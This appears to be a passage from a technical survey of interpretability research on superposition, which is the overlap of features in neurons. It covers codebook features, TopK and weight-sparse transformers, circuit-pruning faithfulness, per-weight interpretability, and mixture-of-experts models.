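If polysemantic neurons come from packing many features into too few neurons, compressing a layer of specialised neurons should produce them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the Sparse Transformer's layers, which has 8,192 neurons. Any number of the dense layer's neurons could be active at once. Its outputs differed from the original's by 7.8% of their variation, so it was a fairly good copy.

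The researchers measured how active each new neuron was, on average, when a given original neuron was active. For each original neuron, about 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of the total activity. About 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of what each new neuron responded to. For example, the four original neurons that contributed most to one new neuron related to parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time.

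The 150 follows roughly from the other numbers. There are eight original neurons for every new one, and each original neuron is spread over 20 new ones, so a new neuron helps represent about 160 original neurons on average. The 20 is more informative because it means the dense layer represents each original neuron with a small group of neurons instead of all 1,024.

The new neurons' weights also reflect the mixture. Averaging the original neurons' weights, in proportion to each one's share of a new neuron's activity, gave a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the new neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled matches. Original neurons that were often active together tended to share more of the same new neurons, much as autoencoders merge features that occur together.

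This is good evidence that compression can produce polysemantic neurons like those in ordinary models. It goes beyond the toy models because the original neurons learned their roles from real text. It doesn't prove that an ordinary language model's neurons became polysemantic this way, since the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one rather than to predict text.

### Replacing activations with codes

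Instead of limiting the neurons, a network can describe its activations with a separate list of learned vectors. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, placed such a list, called a codebook, after the attention heads or MLP layers of a trained transformer. The network finds the k codes whose directions are closest to the activation a, and replaces a with their sum:

a → Σ cᵢ, summed over the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to a

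The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network to work with the replaced activations. A code is either in the sum or not, so it can't carry extra information through a weak activation, as a SoLU neuron can. The later layers receive only this sum, so the codebook, unlike an autoencoder added after training, leaves no unexplained remainder for the network to use.

They first tested this on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to 10 others. The transformer had only 128 neurons in each MLP layer, but they found separate codes for individual states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit. These codes identified states with 97.1% precision, while the best single neuron averaged 70.5% precision when it caught the same share of cases. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers with those of another state made the network predict as though the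 machine were in that state.

However, only 64% of the transitions that the network in this test generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original. The network had codebooks after both the attention heads and the MLP layers, and used one code at a time in each. Using 128 codes at a time raised the share of valid transitions to 96%, but someone interpreting the network must then follow 128 codes at each point.

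The method also made a larger language model, with 410 million parameters, worse. With eight codes per attention head, its loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.41 to 2.74. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so the codebooks raised the loss about as much as making the model 2.5 times smaller. With 100 codes after each MLP layer, the loss was 3.03. Switching on particular codes could still steer the model. Those associated with dragons, for instance, made it write about dragons.

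Codebooks leave superposition in the activation space. The artificial-machine experiments used thousands of codes in 128 dimensions, so the codes' directions have to overlap. But the network records which codes are active, so researchers don't have to recover them from the activation.

### The residual stream stays narrow

The Sparse Transformer's neurons have a similar limitation, because all 8,192 neurons in a layer write to a 256-dimensional stream. At the smallest possible overlap, about 0.06, the coherence guarantee would cover at most eight active directions. In principle, the output of one layer alone could be just sparse enough to read reliably. But the stream also carries the token's starting vector and the outputs of the attention layers and the other MLP layers, and the design doesn't make their sum sparse.

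*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) examines a related problem in a language model whose activations are positive and often sparse. In one part of the model, 8,192 neurons communicate through only 256 dimensions, which creates noise. Of the 67 million possible connections between pairs of neurons, only about 47,000 were stronger than the paper's estimated threshold for separating real signals from this noise. The estimate leaves out negative connections, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

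The researchers also found a few connections with recognisable meanings in a model trained on European Parliament debates. One became stronger after mentions of currencies, in both English and French. Across all pairings of 50 sentences about currencies with 50 about other political matters, this connection was stronger for the currency sentence about 95% of the time. The researchers found these connections by searching for ones that separated such sentences, so the result shows that some connections are selective but not how common they are.

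*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) made the stream itself sparse by applying the TopK rule to the hidden state that each layer passes to the next, so that only 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries could be non-zero. It left the last two layers unrestricted and phased in the rule over the first fifth of training. If each entry represented one feature, the restricted layers would have no superposition, but each could represent at most 2,048 features.

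The models had up to 24 layers and trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. ARC-Easy and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25%.

| 24-layer model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1,024 entries | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| TopK, 1,024 entries | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
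| Dense, 2,048 entries | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| TopK, 2,048 entries | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |

The wider sparse model predicted its validation text about as well as a dense model half as wide, but it scored 24 points lower on ARC-Easy. These results don't support Takahashi and colleagues' description of the sparse models as comparable to dense ones. A sparse model can evidently match a dense one in average loss and still be much less capable. However, the test scores may be unreliable, because some are identical to two decimal places for models with different settings, which suggests errors in the paper's tables.

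The evidence that the entries became more interpretable is also mixed. One measure, of how evenly an entry's activity is spread over the vocabulary, fell from as much as 9.5 in the dense models to between 6 and 7. This is like going from about 13,000 equally active tokens to between 400 and 1,100. The entries did become more selective, but an entry can respond to few tokens and still mix unrelated ones. A low score on a second measure is meant to show that the tokens are related in meaning, but the score is low whenever all pairs of tokens are about equally similar, even if none are related.

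The most useful result is that an entry can keep its meaning across layers. Entry 894 came to respond to the word "work" in nearly all the layers, and increasing it made the model write about machines and power plants. Researchers can therefore follow one entry across layers or stages of training, instead of having to match features between them as they would in an ordinary model.

### Making a wide layer cheap to run

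The Sparse Transformer uses most of its MLP computation to find which neurons to use. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) avoids most of this computation with a separate selection step. The model computes two short lists of scores, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, that determines its score. For a million neurons, the model computes only 2,000 scores, because the entries of two 1,000-entry lists can be paired in a million ways. The computation needed for selection therefore grows with the square root of the number of neurons.

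The layer is divided into several channels, each of which selects eight neurons. If gᵢ is the score of a selected neuron, a channel's output is

Σ gᵢ · wᵢᵒᵘᵗ (wᵢⁱⁿ · z), summed over the eight selected neurons

The neurons have no nonlinear function of their own. Once the model has made its selection, the whole layer is a linear map, which is easier to analyse. Adding a ReLU to the neurons raised the perplexity of a model with 1.2 billion parameters from 18.2 to 21.1.

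Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and compared them with other designs at equal computation. The sparse models had lower perplexity than ordinary dense ones at all four levels of computation, and the largest sparse models used less than 0.1% of their MLP-layer parameters on any token. A very wide, sparse layer therefore doesn't have to use more computation to reach the same performance, though it still needs memory for all its neurons. The two-list method also ties the neurons' scores together, so when each neuron is used isn't fully independent of the others.

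The interpretability tests used only a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug recorded which neurons the model selected for each token and looked for tokens with similar selections. The model selected similar neurons for "Max" and other names, and for "dog" and other animals, but the closest matches for "wore" had no clear connection to it. These tests compare whole sets of neurons, so they don't show whether single neurons are monosemantic. Nobody has yet scored single neurons in the billion-parameter versions, which would show whether a layer can use little compute and also have monosemantic neurons.

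## Removing most of the connections

Limiting how many neurons are active doesn't limit how many connections they have. In the Sparse Transformer, each of a layer's 8,192 neurons still reads from and writes to all 256 entries of the residual stream, so interference can link almost any neuron to any neuron in a later layer. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead restricted the connections by training transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. Each neuron in these transformers can use only a few of the stream's entries, which they call channels.

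Weight-sparse training starts from the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections and no overlapping features. It tries to learn something like that larger network directly. In Adler and Shavit's tasks, superposition reduced the number of neurons needed but not the number of parameters, which is some reason to think this could work without many more non-zero weights.

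### What sparse connections change

A neuron that reads a feature in full needs 20 non-zero weights if the feature occupies 20 channels, but only one if it occupies a single channel. Limiting the number of non-zero weights therefore creates an incentive to put each feature on as few channels as possible. An ordinary model has no such incentive, because its residual stream can be rotated freely. In a weight-sparse model, a rotation would make most of the zero weights non-zero.

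Sparse connections also change the pattern of interference. Suppose the stream has 2,048 channels and each feature's direction has 10 non-zero entries, equal in size and randomly placed. About 95% of pairs of features share no channels, so their overlap is zero. Most of the other pairs share one channel and overlap by 0.1. With dense random directions, nearly every pair overlaps, typically by about 0.02.

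The average squared overlap is 1/2,048 in both cases, so sparse connections don't avoid the Welch limit, and a model with more features than channels still has superposition. But sparse connections concentrate the interference in a few pairs of features, which a researcher could in principle examine one at a time.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues used a design similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 channels, and trained it on Python code that OpenAI's models had written. Each training step has two parts:

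1. AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the largest entries, ignoring sign, and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

A weight that is zero can become nonzero again if its update makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept. Training therefore determines which connections remain, whereas Jermyn and colleagues tried a fixed random pattern of connections in their toy networks.

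The model starts dense, and the limit on non-zero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. By the end, the sparsest models have about one non-zero weight in 1,000. The limit also applies to the biases and to the vectors that represent tokens. Each neuron keeps at least four non-zero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons. Sparser models need larger training steps, so the learning rate rises in proportion to 1/√L₀, where L₀ is the number of non-zero weights. The learning rate is therefore about 32 times higher when one weight in 1,000 is non-zero than when the model is dense.

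The researchers also limited activations, but much less severely. Wherever a layer reads from the stream, computes something or writes back, only the largest quarter of the values can be non-zero. The stream itself can still be dense, because it adds up the outputs of many layers. However, its activations had higher kurtosis in models with sparser weights, meaning a few large values stood out more from the rest. Some activation sparsity made the circuits smaller at a given loss, but too much made the tradeoff worse.

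The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each entry has an obvious meaning. Without the table, the model would have to use some of its few connections to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Searching for a circuit

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give every node a number τᵢ between −1 and 1. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. The search adjusts these numbers to minimise

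task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A small change in τᵢ usually has no effect, because the node switches on or off only at zero. When calculating updates, the search therefore treats this sudden switch as a smooth curve, which gives it a direction to move in.

The circuit must use the same nodes for every prompt and at every position in the text. After the search, the researchers adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached the target loss. They also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final scores, since removing nodes often leaves its probabilities badly calibrated. They tuned the search separately for each model and task, with 256 trial runs each time.

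For three tasks, they also tried to explain the circuit. This took about a day of work per circuit and included removing leftover nodes by hand.

### Closing a string

The simplest of the three circuits closes strings. A Python string can begin with a single or double quotation mark and has to end with the same kind. In this task, the string opens with the token (" or (' and the model has to predict the matching token, ") or ').

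The circuit uses one attention head. A head calculates a query for the current token and a key for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key and puts the results through a softmax, which gives each token a share of the attention. It then adds up another set of numbers, the values, in proportion to those shares. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) breaks the circuit into four steps:

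1. The opening token writes to one channel if it has a single quotation mark and to another if it has a double one.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it gives the type.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The latest token's query is roughly constant and positive, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type.
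4. A positive result raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative result raises the score of the single one.

The softmax lets the head give almost no attention to the text in between. For example, if the query times the key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 50 other tokens, the opening mark gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 50), or about 98%, of the attention.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One way to reach these totals is to count six nodes for the MLP layer and six for the attention head. The MLP layer's nodes are the two channels it reads, its two neurons and the two channels they write to. Four edges lead into the neurons and two lead out. The attention head's nodes are the two channels it reads, a query, a key, a value and the channel it writes to. Its three edges lead into the key, into the value, and from the value to the output. The query needs no edge if it is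 constant.

In the full model, the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. With so few connections, someone might be able to trace the circuit from the weights without first choosing a task. The remaining 32 could have other uses.

The researchers checked parts of the explanation on their whole training distribution. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query, so the constant accounts for about 82% of the query's contribution. One of the circuit's output nodes was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose that node because it was especially clean, and some other nodes were not exactly monosemantic.

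### Predicting a model's mistakes

Another circuit predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A second head predicts two closing brackets if that average is above a threshold.

This method should fail on long lists. In a simplified version, a flat list of 10 tokens has one opening bracket, an average of 0.1 per token, while a nested list of the same length has two, an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list of 40 tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.05, so the method would classify it as flat.

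Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model did make this mistake on long nested lists. They could make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability. These tests are stronger evidence than the circuit's size, because the researchers predicted how the unpruned model would behave on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

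The simplified bracket circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to look up the type. The researchers could only partly explain this circuit. They thought either circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance.

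### The tradeoff between loss and circuit size

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training distribution. The ratio was roughly the same regardless of the target loss the circuits had to reach.

However, the figure of 16 is a ratio of edge counts, and a model with few non-zero weights has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. Having fewer edges makes a circuit easier to understand, but the ratio doesn't show that fewer parts of the model take part in each behaviour. Counting nodes would test that more directly.

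Gao and colleagues also varied the number of non-zero weights, the total size and the amount of training text:

| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total size | Higher | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of non-zero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Usually larger |

Increasing the model's total size helps partly because each non-zero weight can go in more places. Specifying the positions takes about 4.7 bits per non-zero weight when one in 10 entries is non-zero, and about 11.4 bits when one in 1,000 is. The pattern of connections can therefore hold more information with the same number of connections. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, which makes it easier to trace.

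The method has not scaled far. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a model with 20 million non-zero weights has 20 billion entries to store and update during training. OpenAI also acknowledged that large parts of the computation in its much smaller models remained unexplained.

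### Features that stayed mixed

Some concepts were still spread across several nodes that were also used for other things, especially in the more complex tasks, though to a lesser extent than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition within groups of a few nodes may be useful to the model, in which case sparser weights might never remove it. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of units.

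Some nodes were also hard to describe as simply on or off. In the bracket task, one node has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. To test how common this was, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Many circuits still worked, and more did in larger models. More also worked when the models had more non-zero weights, although the circuits were larger. Sparser weights thus seem to make individual nodes somewhat harder to describe as on or off.

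The evidence for less superposition is indirect, because none of these measurements counts features or estimates the overlap between their directions. It comes from smaller circuits, cleaner nodes and more concentrated activations in the stream.

### Why it takes so much computation

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal capability, both to train and to run. They need far more weights, counting zeros, than a dense model to reach the same loss, and current chips run only a little faster when most of those weights are zero.

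AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its Tensor Cores, the units built for this, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The blocks can be as large as 128 by 256. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero and the positions are random, a block of that size contains about 33 non-zero weights, so the chip can almost never skip a block and has to fetch and multiply tens of thousands of zeros to use those 33 weights.

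The slower units can process non-zero weights individually. They run at about a sixteenth of the speed, so in theory they should finish sooner once fewer than about 6% of the weights are non-zero. But Gao and colleagues found that they did so only below 1%, probably because collecting scattered numbers from memory also takes time. If the time is proportional to the number of non-zero weights, a model with one non-zero weight in 1,000 could run its matrix multiplications about 10 times faster this way. That would help considerably but would not close a gap of 100 to 1,000 times.

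Newer Nvidia chips do support one regular pattern of zeros. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications and at most doubles its speed. Training is harder to speed up this way because it also multiplies by the transposed matrix, where the zeros no longer line up in the direction the chip requires. Gao and colleagues tried this pattern and usually got less than double the speed. When 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, the pattern also leaves nearly all the available savings unused.

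Sparse activations may be easier to exploit. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a mild ℓ1 penalty left fewer than 1% of activations non-zero with negligible harm to performance. The paper also presents new programs for Nvidia chips that use this sparsity to save substantial time and memory. These programs show that irregular zeros can sometimes be useful on current hardware, though they don't solve the problem of scattered weights.

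### What better engineering could recover

Gao and colleagues think they could make several parts of this training more efficient. It produces many dead neurons, which use computation but contribute nothing, and it may search inefficiently for the best connections. Starting with a dense network and slowly removing weights also takes a lot of computation, though some of their experiments reached a similar final loss when they removed weights much faster. They have already sped up the selection of the largest values by searching for a suitable threshold instead of sorting them all.

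Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. Training each layer takes three matrix multiplications of about the same size. One calculates the layer's output, one passes the error signal back to its input, and one calculates how to change each weight. The sparse weights are used in only the first two. Even if those took no time, the third would remain, so training would be at most three times faster.

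Most of the computation in the third multiplication is wasted, because the procedure immediately sets nearly all the updated weights back to zero. But which weights survive depends on the updates, so all of the updates have to be calculated first. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating the likely survivors, or choosing them less often. AdamW also uses a lot of memory, because it stores two running averages for every weight, including those set to zero. Discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse.

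They consider one limit fundamental. If the non-zero weights can be anywhere, a chip needs extra wiring to send each one to the right place, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Even specially designed hardware therefore couldn't do as many useful operations in the same area. This is an argument about chip design, without a measurement or estimate of the remaining gap. It assumes the zeros are placed irregularly, so a more regular pattern could avoid some of the overhead, as could a weight-sparse model that divides its work among experts.

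Sparse weights don't always increase the amount of arithmetic. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied sparse training for efficiency, in models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. With the best level of sparsity for the available computation, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with roughly 8 to 10 times fewer operations. But fewer operations don't necessarily mean less time on a chip, and these models weren't trained to have small circuits. The result suggests that much of the extra computing time for Gao and colleagues' models comes from their extreme sparsity, their great width and the current hardware.

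Gao and colleagues aim to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way, even with the improvements they hope for. They have also tried linking sparse models to existing dense ones.

### Circuits that pruning creates

In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Drori counted nodes instead of edges and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, so those results can't be just an effect of counting edges. In one of these tasks, the model had to match "he" or "she" to a name. In the other, it had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. On the third task, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference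 was less pronounced.

Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful, starting with a nonsensical task. Where the text called for "he" or "she", the correct answer was instead "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these right. A comparable circuit for the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

The model had presumably never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have built the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove. There are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so it isn't surprising that some of them do something useful by accident. The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough to show what the full model does.

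Other circuits misrepresented behaviour that the model did have. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when predicting the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the head's remaining values were close to zero except on names. Some nodes also changed roles: one was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model, and another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

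A further test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun that matches the first name gives the same answer as choosing the one that doesn't match the second. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that were almost always wrong on these sentences, as they would be if they followed the second rule.

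Layer normalisation can make circuits look smaller than they are. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, and the normalisation scales them up again, so a few nodes can produce an effect that originally took many. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling made the circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

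The criticism may apply less strongly to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought using averages might have been more faithful, though it required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Drori also stressed that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence of whether sparse training itself is promising.

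Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits weren't fully faithful. Under a stricter test, a circuit should still work when each removed node takes any value it normally has, and theirs often failed. They argue that replacing removed nodes with their averages is more likely to break a circuit than to create one, but the nonsense task shows that a search can find nodes whose removal helps the circuit do the task. They also checked that deleting a circuit ruins the full model's performance, which shows that the nodes matter, but not that they matter for the reason given. The bracket circuit has better support, because it correctly predicted mistakes in the full model.

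The search can also make two models seem more or less alike than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads seemed largely the same in a dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero, but many heads had tied scores, and the similarity fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. A similar list of components is therefore not enough to show that researchers can learn about dense models from sparse ones.

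### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim studied individual weights without searching for circuits. They removed one MLP weight at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact, and recorded where in a collection of text this changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each intended to describe those places.

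To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function said it mattered, and measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovered. They then did the reverse and restored it everywhere else. If removing the weight raises the loss by ΔL, and restoring it only where function f applies leaves the loss L_f above the original loss L₀, then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/ΔL

The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the recovery from the reverse test. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of the text. For example, one weight mattered almost only on the Python words "import" and "from". Restoring it on those words recovered 100% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered 0%.

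The researchers repeated the scoring on text that they had not used to write or choose the functions. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
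| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so extra width can't explain the difference between them. The percentages also understate how much less there is to explain in the sparse model, because about 98% of its weights are zero. For every 100 entries in its matrices, the sparse model has about 1.8 non-zero weights with no reliable description, compared with about 98.5 in the dense model.

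The results still fall far short of explaining either sparse model. Even in the better one, about 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. The functions describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. Nearly all check for particular tokens or immediate neighbours, so they can't express a condition such as being inside an open string. A more capable describer might explain more weights. Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points with the language model used as the describer, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

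Part of the difference arises because single weights in dense models tend to have very small effects, which are hard to measure. On the ten samples of new text, real differences between weights accounted for about 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia-70m. A group of weights in a dense model could also have a clear role even if no single weight in it does. The test therefore supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights more meaningful, but it doesn't measure how understandable a dense model would be if it were analyzed in better units.

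A neuron's input weights can also show that it combines several narrower features. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Whether the neuron looks monosemantic therefore depends on whether "number" counts as one feature or several.

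### Removing connections after training

Deleting most of the weights from an ordinary trained model would take much less computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this also makes circuits smaller, using DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. In one method, Zhang estimated each weight's effect on its layer's output from the weight's size and the strength of its input, removed the weights with the least effect, and then trained the rest further to recover accuracy.

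Pruning made the connections better organised but did not shrink the circuits. A measure of how cleanly the weights divide into separate groups rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed. Reproducing a model's decisions about a single class of image took an average of 15.0% of the nodes (about 11,000) in the dense model and 15.6–15.9% in the pruned models.

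Counting weights would have suggested the opposite. The pruned circuits contained about a third or a ninth as many weights, depending on how many Zhang had removed. But they contained at least as large a share of the remaining weights, so they were smaller only because the whole model was. The edge count behind the 16-fold result has the same weakness, although Drori's count of nodes suggests that sparse training does more than delete edges.

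Zhang's comparison required every circuit to match its own model's decisions equally well. It also limited the rescaling by layer normalisation that Drori had identified, which could otherwise make pruned circuits look smaller than dense ones. Zhang also checked that the circuits contained what each class depended on. In a model with 70% of its weights removed and no further training, restoring the missing weights inside a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

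The result is compatible with the smaller circuits in weight-sparse language models. Zhang removed 70–90% of the weights, compared with up to 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' models, and removing 90% had already reduced accuracy from 83.7% to about 62%. Image classification may also use more of a network than closing a string does. Zhang's explanation is that sparse training lets a model organise its computation around the few connections available, whereas pruning removes connections after the computation has formed without that limit. Training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start would test this directly.

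## Dividing the network into experts

Chips run weight-sparse models slowly because the zeros are scattered. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model skips whole blocks of weights, which chips can do efficiently. It replaces each large MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Developers adopted this design to save computation, and it has become standard. According to Ye, Yuan and Sharkey's *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, all use it. If routing tokens to experts also reduced superposition, developers would get much of the benefit without extra computation.

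### How routing works

A part of the layer called the router gives each of the N experts a score, usually the dot product of the incoming activation x with a learned vector. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight based on that expert's score. The routing sparsity is the share of experts that run on each token, so a smaller share means sparser routing.

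Dividing a network into experts can make its layers wider without using more neurons per token. OLMo-1B, an open dense model, has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the same family, also has 16 layers, but each has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons, and eight experts run on each token. Both models therefore use 8,192 neurons per layer on any token, but in OLMoE these are selected from 65,536. A TopK layer has to compute every neuron to find the strongest, while OLMoE's router computes only 64 scores per layer. The router's selection is much coarser, however, because it switches neurons on and off in groups of 1,024.

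*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) gives a reason to expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Most features are absent on any given token, but a dense layer runs all its neurons on every token, so having rare features share neurons saves computation. An MoE model can save computation by not running the neurons it doesn't need, so sharing them is less useful. Features in different experts also can't interfere inside the expert layer, though they still can in the residual stream, which every expert reads from and writes to.

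### Experts in a toy model

Chaudhari and colleagues added experts to the toy model of superposition, each with its own dimensions. With 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions represented 10 of them, and a model with three two-dimensional experts represented 8. Any feature could interfere with any other in the dense model, but only features in the same expert could interfere in the mixture-of-experts model.

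To measure superposition across experts, they calculated the number of features per dimension:

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of expert e's feature vectors, which is roughly the number of features the expert represents. Each input runs through k experts, and pₑ is how often expert e runs. A result above 1 indicates superposition.

One experiment compared a dense model with three MoE models that divided their dimensions among 4, 10 and 20 experts. Each model had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The MoE models tended to represent only about as many features as they had dimensions.

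The formula may exaggerate this trend. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average weight in the output. If pₑ is the probability, dividing by k gives a proper average because the probabilities add up to k, but if it is the weight, the result would be too small because the weights already add up to 1. This error would grow with the number of experts running at a time, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three MoE models.

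The MoE models also rebuilt the features less accurately than the dense model. Their loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. This result qualifies the paper's suggestion that MoE models may become more interpretable without losing performance. However, the MoE models used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on each input. In separate experiments with smaller models, adding experts while keeping the number of active dimensions fixed lowered the average loss. Routing can apparently reduce both superposition and loss for the same computation, provided there is enough memory for the extra experts.

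Routing also makes the model lose a feature when only one expert runs and two active features belong to different experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a construction that avoids this by giving every possible combination of active features its own expert. That takes 190 experts with 20 features and two active at a time, but would take about 5 × 10⁶⁶ with 100,000 features and 16 active. The toy router also has an unrealistic advantage because it reads the original list of features, while a language model's router reads the residual stream, where the features may already overlap.

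Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for the abrupt phase changes seen in dense toy models, using two or three features and one active expert. The dense models showed these abrupt changes, but the transitions mostly became gradual as the number of experts increased. When each feature was absent roughly 50% to 70% of the time, outcomes in some MoE models varied even between neighbouring settings. A likely reason is that each expert receives only the inputs routed to it, so features have different frequencies inside an expert than in the data as a whole.

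Routing didn't guarantee clean features in larger toy models. In 100 models with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not represent even one feature without superposition. Starting the router with a separate set of features for each expert reduced that number to 335.

### Neurons in real experts

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained language models. They applied sparse probes to six MoE and six dense models. These probes use a few neurons to predict whether a concept is present. The 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, code and simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit.

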